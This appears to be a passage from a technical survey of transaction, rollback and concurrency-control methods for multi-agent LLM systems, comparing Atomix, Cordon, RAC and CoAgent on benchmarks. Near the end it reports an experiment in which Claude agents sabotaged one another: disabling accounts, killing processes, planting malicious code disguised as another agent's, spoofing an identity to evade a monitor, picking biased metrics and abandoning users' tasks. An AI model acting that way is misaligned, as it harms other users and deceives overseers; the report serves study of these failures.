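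In the basic saga design, a programmer decides on the steps and their compensations beforehand, whereas an agent chooses its steps as it goes. But sagas also allow a program to supply each compensation only when its step is about to commit, along with any values it needs. A harness could do the same by recording the cancellation call, with the confirmation number, as soon as a booking succeeds. It should save this record outside the agent's context, because compaction might drop the number and a crash could erase it.

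### Why restoring a checkpoint isn't enough

Many agent frameworks save *checkpoints*, which are copies of the agent's own state, and return to the latest one after a failure. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that this restores the agent's memory but not a booking, an email or a change on a remote server. In the trip example, the two can drift apart like this:

| Event | Agent's context | Hotel's records |
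|---|---|---|
| The harness saves a checkpoint | No booking | No booking |
| The agent books a room | Booking H1 | Booking H1 |
| The harness crashes and restores the checkpoint | No booking | Booking H1 |
| The agent continues and books a room | Booking H2 | Bookings H1 and H2 |

After the restore, the agent has also lost the confirmation number it needs to cancel H1. An idempotency key would prevent the second booking, but only if the hotel supports them and the agent's new request reuses the original key.

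Even local files can be hard to restore. In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) scripted five sequences in which an agent takes a bad step, and ran each three times. Git's restore command left a median of 73 differences because it didn't remove new, untracked files, and none of the 15 runs could continue properly. Resetting the repository and deleting untracked files worked in 12 runs, but failed when the bad step had changed file permissions that Git doesn't record. Their own system, Cordon, makes changes in a separate view of the files and discards that view on failure. With it, all 15 runs could continue. The researchers chose the sequences themselves, but untracked files and changed permissions are ordinary results of running shell commands.

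### Undoing a change that others have built on

A compensation that restores an old value can also cause a lost update if someone else has changed the value since. Garcia-Molina and Salem use an airline as their example. Suppose a flight has 80 reservations. Agent A reserves a seat, which makes 81, and agent B reserves another, which makes 82. If A then undoes its reservation by resetting the count to 80, B's reservation is no longer counted. A should subtract one instead, which leaves 81.

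Subtracting one works because the order of the two reservations doesn't matter. In other cases, no undo is safe. If agent A creates a customer account, agent B adds an order to it, and A then deletes the account, B's order belongs to a customer who doesn't exist. A's log doesn't include B's actions, so running A's compensations in reverse order would not prevent this.

The system could undo B's order too, but it would need a record of which actions depend on which, and B may already have finished and reported success. It could ask a person or an agent to decide, which takes time. Or it could make B wait to use the account until A has committed.

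### How Atomix classifies actions

Atomix, the system that Mohammadi and colleagues tested against locks, combines compensation with holding actions back. A small piece of code around each tool, called an *adapter*, declares which resources a call touches and which class its effect belongs to:

| Class | Examples | When the tool runs | If the transaction aborts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Database write, refundable booking | Immediately | Atomix runs the compensation |
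| Bufferable | Local file write, change to data in memory | At commit | Atomix discards the write |
| Irreversible | Email, money transfer | At commit | Atomix discards the request |

In the trip example, the agent books the hotel immediately and receives a real confirmation. When it then tries to email the customer, Atomix holds the message and returns an acknowledgement that it is queued. If the flight fails, Atomix cancels the hotel and drops the email. A saga would have sent the email at once, and no compensation can unsend it.

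The classes are only approximate. Some bookings can be reversed for a fee, which Atomix reports as something it couldn't undo. A held action can't give the agent a real result. This rarely matters for a confirmation email, but it does matter if the agent needs a transfer's reference number for its next step.

### The commit rule

Atomix must determine when it can safely release what it holds. It numbers transactions in order and records each one's footprint, the set of resources it reads and may change. When all of a transaction's calls have finished, the *orchestrator*, the program that coordinates the agents, *seals* the footprint. If a tool later produces another read or write for that transaction, Atomix aborts the transaction. Without the seal, Atomix could check every resource in the footprint and still miss one that the agent used.

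Each resource r has a *frontier*, a number that marks how far work on it has progressed. The orchestrator may raise frontier(r) to e only when every transaction numbered below e that touches r has committed or aborted. A sealed transaction T with number e(T) may commit only when

frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r in its footprint.

(If a transaction's reads and effects have different numbers, e(T) is the highest.) In this invented example, agent A has transaction 5, agent B has transaction 6, and both use order 17:

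| Event | Frontier of order 17 | Transaction 5 | Transaction 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents have read the order | 5 | Open | Open |
| B finishes first | 5 | Open | Sealed, but waits because 5 < 6 |
| A finishes | 5 | Commits its change, because 5 ≥ 5 | Waits |
| The orchestrator raises the frontier | 6 | Committed | Aborts and retries, because the order has changed since B read it |

The frontier shows only that all earlier work on the order is over, so as a last step Atomix checks versions to see whether that work changed anything B had read. Each resource has its own frontier, so A's transaction would not have delayed B if B had used order 18 instead.

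Atomix doesn't check whether an action makes sense, but a developer can add a final test for this before the commit. In 22 attempts to commit something invalid, Atomix accepted all 22 without such a test and none with it.

Reversible actions remain a weak point because they take effect before the commit. Suppose transaction 5 changes order 17, transaction 6 reads the new value, and transaction 5 then aborts and restores the old one. Mohammadi and colleagues say that Atomix prevents such dirty reads between transactions it controls. But in their published algorithm, a resource's version rises only when a transaction commits, so the version check alone would not catch this case. People and programs outside Atomix can also see the temporary value.

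### Recovery from injected faults

Mohammadi and colleagues first tested whether Atomix helps an agent finish its work when tools fail. GPT-4.1 handled 30 retail tasks from τ-bench while the test program made 10 or 30 percent of tool calls go wrong. A call could fail before it ran, take effect but lose its reply, time out or arrive twice, and compensations could fail too. A task counted as a clean success only if the agent completed it without duplicates or leftover effects.

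The researchers wrote simplified versions of the competing methods in the same test program. In one of them, *Try-Confirm-Cancel*, a tool makes a tentative reservation that is later confirmed or cancelled.

| Method | Clean success, 10% faults | Clean success, 30% faults |
|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 73% | 57% |
| Checkpoint replay | 63% | 53% |
| Try-Confirm-Cancel | 40% | 3% |
| Saga | 37% | 7% |
| Lock, log and rollback | 33% | 3% |
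| Atomix without frontiers | 30% | 3% |
| No protection | 27% | 0% |
| Version checks | 23% | 7% |

At the higher rate, Atomix succeeded in 17 tasks and checkpoint replay in 16. In a larger comparison at the lower rate, with 114 runs for each method, Atomix succeeded in 67 and checkpoint replay in 61. Both differences are too small to distinguish the methods. Checkpoint replay may have had an advantage here, because τ-bench's simulated shop ran inside the test program. Restoring the whole program would also restore the shop, which isn't possible with a real one.

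Atomix's lead over the other methods is large, but it depends on the type and timing of the faults. With a 30 percent fault rate, even a task of ten tool calls has a 3 percent chance that every call works, so a method has to recover from nearly every fault. When faults came in bursts, at an overall rate of about 12 percent, Atomix succeeded in 67 percent of tasks and the unprotected agent in 60 percent. With duplicate deliveries alone, the unprotected agent did better than Atomix, 73 percent to 67. Atomix's advantage came mainly from lost replies, where it succeeded in 63 percent of tasks and the unprotected agent in 30 percent.

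The models are also old. The GPT-4.1 version dates from April 2025, and even without faults it completed only six of ten tasks with Atomix. The researchers repeated the test with GPT-5 on websites and Claude Sonnet 4 on desktop programs, both from 2025. At the higher fault rate, Atomix and checkpoint replay again had similar scores, 57 and 53 percent on websites and 37 percent each on desktop programs. The method using a lock, a log and rollback scored 48 percent on websites and 32 percent on desktop programs, so its 3 percent on τ-bench doesn't hold for other tasks. A newer model might recover from more faults on its own, which could narrow the gaps further.

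### Emails that should not go out

Another test measured whether each method could hold back an email when the work it belonged to failed. The workflow used a real mail and web endpoint. The transaction aborted for one of five reasons, with 100 trials for each:

| Method | Tool failure | Another plan chosen | Stale read | Final check failed | Timeout | Invalid emails sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
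| Atomix | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 500 |
| Try-Confirm-Cancel | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 500 |
| Lock, log and rollback | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 500 |
| Checkpoint replay | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 200 of 500 |
| Saga | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 400 of 500 |
| No protection | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 500 of 500 |

"Another plan chosen" means the agent tried several plans at once, and the email belonged to one it later abandoned. In a separate set of trials, every method delivered all 500 valid emails, so none achieved its score by blocking everything.

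The result hardly depends on the model, because a saga sends an email when the agent asks for it, and a checkpoint that restarts a failed step may send it again. This makes the result more certain than the fault test's result, but less surprising. It supports holding the email back, which three of the methods did, more than it supports Atomix specifically. Mohammadi and colleagues base their case for Atomix on convenience. They estimate that each tool needs about 17 lines of declarations, compared with about 50 for Try-Confirm-Cancel and 30 for the method using a lock, a log and rollback.

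### Faults and conflicts together

The last test combined several problems. Four agents worked on two orders, some cancelling and others changing them. Each agent read an order, paused, wrote to it and sent an irreversible confirmation. Faults occurred between the write and the confirmation. A run counted as clean if it had no conflicting changes, outdated writes, wrongly sent confirmations or duplicates.

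| Method | Clean runs, 10% faults | Clean runs, 30% faults |
|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 84% | 65% |
| Version checks | 82% | 62% |
| Workflow lock | 81% | 62% |
| Try-Confirm-Cancel | 79% | 63% |
| Saga | 68% | 24% |
| No protection | 67% | 17% |
| Checkpoint replay | 63% | 25% |

The first four methods are statistically tied, even with 300 runs per figure. Mohammadi and colleagues still prefer Atomix because the lock made agents wait 95.9 ms on average and version checks rejected commits. The difference between Atomix and version checks is less clear, however, because Atomix also aborts and retries a transaction with a stale read.

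When the researchers replaced the pause with a call to GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, Atomix had 27 clean runs out of 30 and Try-Confirm-Cancel had 28. Atomix waited 635 ms per run, versus 1,651 ms for the workflow lock. The call took about 700 ms, so agents that spend minutes on inference could wait much longer.

### What Atomix depends on

Atomix trusts the adapters' declarations. The researchers introduced errors into them and ran 200 trials with each:

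| Error in the declaration | Result in 200 trials |
|---|---|
| Too many resources listed | No faults, but less parallel work |
| Too few resources listed | 66 conflicting changes |
| Irreversible action put in the wrong class | 17 actions leaked |
| Compensation missing | 35 effects remained, with an alert |

In the email test, giving the email tool the wrong class led to 300 invalid emails, so listing too many resources is the safer mistake. For a general command shell, that might mean listing the entire machine, which would make Atomix treat unrelated commands as conflicts.

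Atomix also controls only the calls that go through its adapters, so an agent with an unrestricted shell could bypass it, just as it could bypass Claim Plane and STORM. Atomix also relies on the orchestrator to raise the frontier at the right time. All 200 trials had conflicting changes when the orchestrator raised the frontier too early, and all 200 stopped when it never raised it. An agent that hangs can therefore block later transactions on the same resource until the orchestrator stops waiting for it.

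Atomix also has the limit that Trofimov and Novikov identified for several irreversible actions. If a money transfer succeeds but the accompanying email keeps failing, Atomix can only retry, stop and report what happened.

Reporting which transactions weren't fully undone is still useful, because a person can then repair them. When compensations failed 30 percent of the time, Atomix didn't fully undo 43 of 600 transactions, but it correctly identified all 43. In a run without this reporting, it labeled 36 incompletely undone transactions as clean.

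### Compensation from a plan or from a log

SagaLLM uses language models to manage the recovery. It extends the saga with a graph that records which operations depend on which, and under what conditions. After a failure, it uses the graph to choose what to undo or replan. In one of Chang and Geng's examples, a traffic alert affects a wedding guest's journey, and the graph shows which later errands have to change. Separate validation agents, each with a small context, check important steps.

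Chang and Geng report that SagaLLM plans and handles constraints better than single models. Their results mostly measure planning, so they don't establish whether SagaLLM's compensations work on live services. Chang and Geng also require concurrent workflows to give the same result as running them in sequence, although they say SagaLLM relaxes isolation. Compensation alone can't ensure that result, since other workflows may already have used the effects it reverses.

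*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) handles rollback in ordinary code. RAC logs every tool call. When a call fails, RAC retries it if the error looks temporary, then uses a model to find an alternative tool. If neither works, it runs compensating actions for the completed calls in reverse order and adds a report to the agent's context, so the agent can continue with an accurate account of what happened.

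RAC needs to match each reversible tool with the tool that reverses it. A developer can list the pairs or add an MCP annotation that, for example, names `cancel_flight` as the compensation for `book_flight`. MCP's standard annotations don't include this information. If the developer supplies neither, RAC uses a language model to find the pair, which brings back some of the uncertainty that the log was meant to remove.

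The researchers compared RAC with SagaLLM and with a plain agent, all using Gemini 2.5 Flash. On five planning tasks whose descriptions mentioned the possible failures, the plain agent succeeded in all 15 runs, so these tasks give little reason to add a recovery system. SagaLLM used between 52,000 and 250,000 tokens per task, and RAC between 9,000 and 33,000. Three new tasks had failures that the instructions didn't mention:

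| Task | Plain agent | Plain agent with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine fails temporarily | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| A machine fails permanently | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The third of three flight bookings always fails | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The flight task is the closest test of compensation because the agent had to cancel the first two bookings. With GPT-5.4, a stronger model, every method failed the flight task in all three runs, while the plain agent now solved the second task every time. Three runs are too few for firm conclusions either way.

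The comparison with SagaLLM is also uncertain, because its published code didn't run properly and Perera and colleagues had to repair it. The repaired version could get stuck in replanning. In a test without limits on the second task, it used five million tokens and made 34,000 unnecessary compensations.

RAC has a serious gap with irreversible actions. If it can't find a compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects, which is right for a tool that prints text but wrong for one that sends email. It also rolls back everything, including steps the agent could have kept, such as a hotel booking that would suit another flight. And its log covers only its own agents' calls, so it can't detect when an unrelated agent's work depends on a booking RAC is about to cancel.

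### Checking the whole task before releasing anything

Cordon delays more than Atomix does. It keeps local changes in its separate view of the files and puts outward-facing actions in an *outbox*. It also tracks which earlier results the agent used to produce each later one. Cordon checks the whole task against its rules before committing. It then either applies the changes and releases the actions, or discards them all.

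This can expose problems that cannot be seen in any single call. In Chen and colleagues' example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a Slack message for the team. Each step is normal on its own, but the message may contain information derived from the secret. Cordon can stop the message because it is still in the outbox.

The outbox is less suitable for bookings. An agent needs to know whether a room is available before it chooses a flight, and it can't find out while the booking request waits in the outbox. Atomix avoids this problem by making refundable bookings immediately, but it then has to cancel some of them.

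Chen and colleagues built 45 risky workflows and ran them with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Without protection, the agent carried out the forbidden action in all 45. The researchers' versions of existing defences stopped 14, detected another five only after the damage and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers designed the workflows around risks that Cordon's rules cover, such as mass deletion and leaked secrets, so the perfect score doesn't show how it would handle other risks.

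When a user approved every risky action, the average task took 31.4 seconds, compared with 25.6 without Cordon. When the user rejected risky actions, the average fell to 23.6 seconds because many tasks ended early. On ordinary tasks from τ-bench and Terminal-Bench, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it. Cordon checks that its staged changes are still consistent before applying them and takes locks in a fixed order to avoid deadlock, but Chen and colleagues didn't test several agents working at once.

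### Keeping failed attempts out of later work

A failed attempt can also mislead the agent that made it, because wrong files and conclusions may remain in its workspace and context. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) describes a data-analysis agent that treats each cycle of exploring data, running code and checking the result as a small transaction. If the check fails, the agent discards the cycle's files, leaves its intermediate steps out of memory and tries again with feedback from the check. It carries only successful cycles into later context.

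They also redefine the standard database guarantees for agents. Their version of atomicity requires the system to reverse or compensate for whatever it can after a failure, and their version of isolation allows agents to share information under a stated policy. These are general goals for agent systems, and the experiments cover only part of them.

Sun and colleagues' agent scored 74.6 percent on the 104 data-science tasks of KramaBench with the open-weight model Qwen3.5-397B, while Claude Code scored 64.0 percent with the same model. With the stronger GLM-5.2, the gap was only about three points, 77.4 to 74.2. The most relevant comparison used the benchmark's environmental tasks, where their agent's score fell from 90.0 to 78.3 when failed attempts stayed in the workspace and memory.

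That drop suggests that discarding failed work helps, but scores on these tasks vary. With the same model, Claude Code scored 70.2 on them in the main comparison and averaged 63.9 over three runs in another. Sun and colleagues didn't measure how well their agent cancels actions in outside services, or whether one agent can safely undo work that another has used.

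## Telling agents about conflicts and letting them repair their work

If one agent changes something that another has already used, the system can tell the second agent and let it decide what to redo. CoAgent, which Lyu and colleagues described in a June 2026 preprint, is built around this idea. Locks and version checks make an agent wait or restart because ordinary transaction code can't determine whether a conflict matters. A language model often can, so CoAgent leaves the response to the agent.

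Suppose an agent has read a project's notes file, and another agent then adds a line to a log in that file. The first agent can carry on because its plan doesn't depend on the log, but a version check on everything it had read would reject its work. If a change does matter, the agent can redo only the few steps that relied on the old value. In the canary run, where a release agent copied a faulty image just before a repair agent replaced it, the release agent would need to correct only the canary's image.

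### Why notifying everyone may never end

The simplest design lets every agent write immediately and notifies every other agent that the write might affect. Lyu and colleagues show with a small example that this can go on forever. Agent A has to set x to half of y, and agent B has to set y to half of x. Suppose both values start at 8 and the agents work at the same pace:

| Step | Agent A | Agent B | x | y |
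|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | reads y = 8 | reads x = 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | writes x = 4 | writes y = 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | learns that y is 4, writes x = 2 | learns that x is 4, writes y = 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | learns that y is 2, writes x = 1 | learns that x is 2, writes y = 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each correction is right when an agent makes it, but it makes the other agent's value outdated. This is a livelock, and using a better model would not fix it. If the agents rounded down to whole numbers, they would stop at zero, which is also wrong because neither order produces it. Running A before B gives x = 4 and y = 2, and running B before A gives x = 2 and y = 4.

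The loop arises because notifications travel in both directions. CoAgent therefore gives every agent a rank when the work starts, and sends notifications only from lower ranks to higher ones. With A at rank 1 and B at rank 2, the example ends:

| Step | Agent A, rank 1 | Agent B, rank 2 | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | reads y = 8 | reads x = 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | writes x = 4 | writes y = 4 | 4 | 4 |
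| 2 | receives no notification | learns that x is 4, writes y = 2 | 4 | 2 |

The result is the same as if A and B had run in that order. Serializability also permits the opposite order, but CoAgent has to choose before anyone knows which order would need fewer repairs.

### Reads, writes and notifications under a fixed order

Lyu and colleagues call the protocol *Monotonic Trajectory Pre-Order*, or MTPO. For each object, such as a file, a database row or a deployment, CoAgent keeps a list of writes sorted by the agents' ranks instead of by time. When all the agents finish, the live object should have the value produced by applying the writes in that order.

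When an agent reads, it sees its own writes and those of lower-ranked agents, but not those of higher-ranked agents. Even if B had already set y to 4 when A first read it, A would still get 8.

CoAgent can produce the older value in several ways. For files and records, it keeps a copy after every write. For something it can't copy, such as the list of running containers, it can save the output of the listing command after every write. An arbitrary database query has to run on the live database, so CoAgent undoes the higher-ranked writes, runs the query and notifies the agents whose writes it undid. The drawback of this last method is that one agent's query can temporarily remove another agent's work.

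**Writes.** A write normally takes effect on the live system immediately. It is *late* if an agent with a higher rank, meaning one later in the chosen order, has already written to the same object. Suppose B, at rank 2, sets a configuration key to "off", and then A, at rank 1, sets it to "on". CoAgent records A's write in the list but leaves the key at "off", because B would have overwritten A's value in the chosen order.

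A read-modify-write needs more work. Suppose a stock count is 100, A's task is to double it, and B's is to add 10. The chosen order puts A first, so the result should be 210. If B acts first, the count becomes 110, and A would then double it to 220. CoAgent instead reverses B's addition, lets A double 100 to 200, and then reapplies the addition.

Lyu and colleagues describe that last step in two ways. In their overview, CoAgent reapplies the undone writes itself, but in their account of live objects, it notifies the agent, which decides whether to try again. Letting the agent decide uses more inference but is safer if it based its write on the old value.

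In CoAgent, an agent can't take an irreversible action, such as a payment, until every lower-ranked agent has committed and CoAgent tells it to proceed. This rule applies regardless of what the other agents are working on, so an agent at rank 10 could wait for nine others that never touch the account. Atomix avoids this delay by tracking progress separately for each resource.

If a lower-ranked agent changes something that a higher-ranked agent has read, CoAgent notifies the reader by adding the new value to its context before its next inference. The reader can keep, revise or withdraw the operations that used the old value. A notification can also make an agent resume work after it has finished its task, so CoAgent delays each commit until no notifications are pending.

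### Preparing to undo a write

CoAgent needs a compensation for every write it may have to reverse, and it often can't create one after the write. Once a command has deleted a database, for example, nothing is left to rebuild it from. Each writing tool therefore has three parts. The *prepare* part saves whatever an undo would need, such as the database's structure and rows. The *exec* part makes the change, and the *reverse* part can restore the earlier state. CoAgent keeps the saved data until the agent commits.

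An unrestricted shell doesn't fit this scheme, because shell commands don't specify what they read and write or how to undo them. Lyu and colleagues add a second kind of agent, the *ToolSmith*, which can inspect the target system but can't change it. A working agent that lacks a tool describes what it needs or submits the shell command it would run. The ToolSmith then determines what the command reads and writes, adds a way to undo it, and returns a tool.

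In a test on 71 AIOpsLab tasks, the ToolSmith started with no tools and ended with 25, of which 12 could write, and it had built half of them within the first 13 tasks. Agents with these tools solved 63 tasks, while an agent with an ordinary shell solved 45. The agents with the tools also took 80 percent as much time and cost 86 percent as much.

This test didn't involve conflicts between working agents. The ToolSmith also kept one session across all 71 tasks, so its growing collection of tools carried hints from earlier faults. For instance, a tool for listing service ports suggests comparing the ports. The result supports building up such a collection but doesn't show that the declared footprints were complete.

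### What the proof assumes

Lyu and colleagues sketch a proof that CoAgent's runs are serializable once every agent has finished and no notification is outstanding. It rests on three assumptions:

1. *Individual success*: Each agent would complete its task if it ran alone from a suitable starting state. The tasks must also be compatible, so that every serial order gives each agent such a state.
2. *Well-formed actions*: Agents change and read shared state only through registered tools, the tools stay within their declared footprints, and an agent deals with a notification before it acts again.
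3. *Self-healing*: A notified agent correctly judges whether the change affects its plan, and rewrites exactly the operations that depended on the old value.

The proof rearranges the run so that all reads and writes happen in order of their agents' ranks. CoAgent has already arranged the writes this way by undoing and reordering them. The reads also fit, assuming that a notified agent behaves as if it had seen the new value from the beginning. Every arrow in the precedence graph then points from a lower rank to a higher one, so the graph has no loop.

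Self-healing is the weakest of these assumptions. CoAgent's guarantee fails if the model dismisses a change that mattered. Even a model that notices the change may repair too little, because its context still contains the plan it based on the old value. It may patch that plan even if it would have chosen a different one had it known the new value. Two-phase locking gives a serializable result however poorly the model reasons, provided that the agents use the locks and the system can undo a deadlock victim's writes.

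### Five protocols on ten pairs of tasks

To test the protocol, Lyu and colleagues took five tasks from AIOpsLab and five from WorkBench, a simulated office with calendars, email and customer records. Tasks in these benchmarks don't compete for the same objects, so the researchers wrote a second task to conflict with each one. They also wrote checks of whether the final state matched the result of running the two tasks one after the other, in either order.

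They ran each of the ten pairs ten times under each of five protocols, using DeepSeek V4 Flash, a low-cost model. All five protocols ran on CoAgent's own software and used the same declared footprints. An agent that had to restart five times in a row counted as a failure.

| Protocol | Result over 100 trials | Speed compared with serial | Tokens compared with serial |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | Reference for correctness | 1× | 1× |
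| No coordination | 13% passed | About 1.5× | About the same |
| Two-phase locking | 0.81 deadlocks per trial | 1.04× | Substantially more |
| Version checks | 0.95 aborts per trial | 0.93× | 1.83× |
| CoAgent | About 5% below serial correctness | 1.4× | 1.15× |

Two agents can't double the speed here, because a pair finishes only when its slower task does. The uncoordinated runs show roughly how much time concurrency could save, and CoAgent saved most of that time. Locks and version checks also made the results much more reliable than no coordination did, but lost nearly all of the speedup. On the worst pair, version checks used 2.33 times as many tokens as the serial run.

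In five of CoAgent's 100 trials, the agent received the notification but misjudged whether it mattered. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be from about 2 to 11 percent. Lyu and colleagues expect stronger models to do better, which seems likely, but they didn't test this.

Even a 5 percent error rate would add up in larger groups. Five agents form ten pairs. If every pair had one conflict that mattered, and agents had a 5 percent chance of misjudging each one, at least one error would occur in 40 percent of runs.

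The version checks in this comparison also wasted a lot of work, because a conflict made the agent restart its task. STORM rejects a single edit and lets the agent keep its context, which should waste much less. The experiment shows that notifications beat complete restarts on these tasks, but not how they compare with a check like STORM's.

### The canary run under each protocol

One of the ten pairs was the canary case. Lyu and colleagues give a timeline for one run under each protocol:

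| Protocol | Running time | Canary's image |
|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 seconds | Correct |
| No coordination | 31.8 seconds | Wrong |
| Two-phase locking | 53.1 seconds | Correct |
| Version checks | 63.7 seconds | Correct |
| CoAgent | 32.8 seconds | Correct |

The deadlock described earlier slowed the locked run. In the run with version checks, the release agent first surveyed the cluster, which put every deployment into its read set, so all three repairs conflicted with that survey. The repair agent committed first, and the release agent failed its check at the end and repeated everything, which wasted about 32 seconds of work. The release agent couldn't tell from the rejection which reading had gone out of date.

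In Lyu and colleagues' general description of the test, version checks abort an agent at the first conflict, but in this run the release agent continued until it tried to commit. Aborting at the first conflict would have taken less time, so the 63.7 seconds may overstate how slow version checks need to be.

In CoAgent's run, the repair agent had the lower rank. It restored geo's image after 15.7 seconds, and CoAgent sent the new value to the release agent, which had read the old one. The release agent read geo again, concluded that only the canary's image was affected and corrected it in one call, 6.4 seconds after the repair. It kept the rest of the deployment, and neither agent had to wait. The run used 20 percent more tokens than the serial one.

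The ranks also determined which agent had to make the correction. If the release agent had come first, it would have kept the bad image, and CoAgent would have notified the repair agent of the new deployment. The repair agent would then have had to recognise the canary as a fourth faulty deployment, which it failed to do when it saw the canary in the uncoordinated run. A notification might have made the connection clearer, but this run may have succeeded partly because the order gave the release agent the easier decision.

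### Limits of the evidence for notifications

The comparison used conflicts that Lyu and colleagues designed, and it involved only two agents at a time. The result may not hold for twenty agents, because one repair can then trigger others. Suppose that every agent reads what all lower-ranked agents write, and that agent 1 makes a late change. Agent 2 makes one repair, agent 3 has to react to both of those writes, agent 4 to four, and agent 5 to eight. Agents can avoid some of this by handling several notifications together, and the chain always ends because notifications only go to higher-ranked agents.

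Missing footprints would also cause silent failures, because CoAgent can't notify an agent about an unrecorded read. Lyu and colleagues didn't test CoAgent with incomplete declarations, although Mohammadi and colleagues did test Atomix that way.

Agents sometimes make assumptions about code they haven't read. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) gives an example in which one agent writes a lookup function that returns a list, while another writes code that expects a dictionary. If the second agent guessed the format without looking for the function, there is no recorded read for a notification to correct.

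*SWE-Touch* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2026) provides independent evidence that agents respond poorly to changes in their workspace. The researchers inserted plausible but obstructive edits into code that an agent needed for its task, and accompanied them with a message from the simulated user. Agents sometimes left the conflicting code in place, and sometimes replaced it without inspecting the repository carefully enough or testing the affected behaviour.

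This is harder than correcting the canary's image because the agent has to reconcile the user's edit with the original request, and the edit may affect code elsewhere. Still, the result shows that a model that works well on its own can fail to repair its work correctly even when it is told about a change. CoAgent's five errors in 100 trials are therefore not a safe estimate of the error rate for large code changes.

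Agents can also exchange information before a conflict occurs. With the same amount of computation, *AgentRoom* compares agents that announce their file claims and current status with agents that work in parallel and merge at the end. It attributes the improvement to the announcements, not to the underlying conflict-free data type. Announcements can prevent some collisions, but an agent can announce only changes it has already planned.

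### When nobody explains the change

CoAgent can send notifications because every tool call passes through it. But programmers may each run their own coding agent without such a program, and the agents may not know about each other. An agent that then finds its work missing has to guess what happened.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents guessed badly. The company based the experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use. In each run, three copies of one Claude model worked in Claude Code on separate virtual machines. All three were told to migrate a Python backend on a fourth machine, each to a different programming language. At first, none knew that the others existed. The researchers watched for four hours and ran 120 episodes with each model.

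All the models quickly concluded that someone was obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage the others while protecting their own work. They disabled the other agents' accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly found and killed competing processes. Some planted malicious code that appeared to belong to another agent. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its Rust backend identify itself as the TypeScript version so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring program would leave it running.

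Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended:

| Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|
| Force | One agent locked the others out |
| Passivity | All but one agent stopped taking part |
| Truce | All the agents agreed on a resolution |
| Not settled | The conflict continued to the end |

Ninety-eight percent of episodes with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled, with dozens unsettled for each model. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly reached an outcome within two hours.

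The 98 percent figure measures only how the episodes ended. In some of them, a Mythos 5 agent locked the others out and later restored their access. Anthropic found that more capable models weren't consistently better at cooperating and could take forceful action sooner.

In many of the truces, the agents removed their malicious code, explained the conflict in commit messages or text files, and asked a human to step in. In several Mythos 5 episodes, they held a performance contest between the three languages. The Rust agent looked for metrics that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. After losing, the Go and TypeScript agents gave up the migrations their users had asked for. Anthropic counts such an agreement as a truce, although it left two of the three instructions unfulfilled.

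These rates don't indicate how often agents come into conflict in ordinary use, because Anthropic deliberately assigned incompatible tasks and the agents had enough control over the shared machine to lock each other out. The experiment also had no comparison group in which the agents knew about each other from the start, so it can't show how many conflicts an early explanation would have prevented.

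### Similar agents on shared work

Using three copies of one model may have made the escalation worse, since each copy was likely to respond to an obstacle in the same way. Anthropic saw this similarity in other experiments. When 30 agents started building a game at the same moment, 18 chose the same name for their Git branch. A harness that starts several copies of a model should therefore assign branch names, ports and temporary directories itself.

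In another test, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with programs that retried 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. Retrying is reasonable for one agent but fails when every agent retries at the same high rate.

Anthropic also compared how groups of 10 to 80 agents built a game in a shared repository. Agents based on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 edited the same files, but often made conflicting changes and abandoned many of them. Agents based on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents did substantial work on shared files and still merged a high proportion of their changes. The games were poor with every model, so these results show how well the agents handled conflicts, not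 how well they built games.

### Conflicting goals and races

Agents interfere with each other in both the canary run and the migration experiment, but only the canary run is a race, because running its tasks one after the other, in either order, gives both users what they asked for. No order satisfies both users in the migration experiment, because if one agent converts the backend to Rust and the next converts it to Go, the second migration removes the result of the first. These tasks violate CoAgent's assumption that every serial order gives each agent a suitable starting point, and Lyu and colleagues would call this a specification failure.

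Concurrency control could keep the backend consistent through the three migrations, but it could not give all three users the language they had requested. With a lock, the agents would take turns and the last would decide the language. With version checks, an agent would learn that its copy was outdated, read the new code and restart its own migration. CoAgent would also give precedence to the last agent in its order.

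An agent that finds an unexpected change can't easily tell whether another agent has fixed an error or is following an opposite instruction. If it was a fix, the right response may be to read the new value and adjust one field. If the instructions are opposed, adjusting the code will only restart the conflict, and the agent should ask its user. CoAgent's notification in the canary run included the object's name and new value, which was enough for the correction. To tell the two cases apart, an agent would also need to know the purpose of the change, or at least be able to ask the agent that made it.

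Agents don't always make good use of such information when they get it from each other. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options. Each agent had only some of the relevant facts, and the facts that all four had favored the wrong option. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85 percent of episodes, and groups using the other models did so in 17 to 36 percent. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so most of the errors came from how the groups shared and weighed what their members knew.
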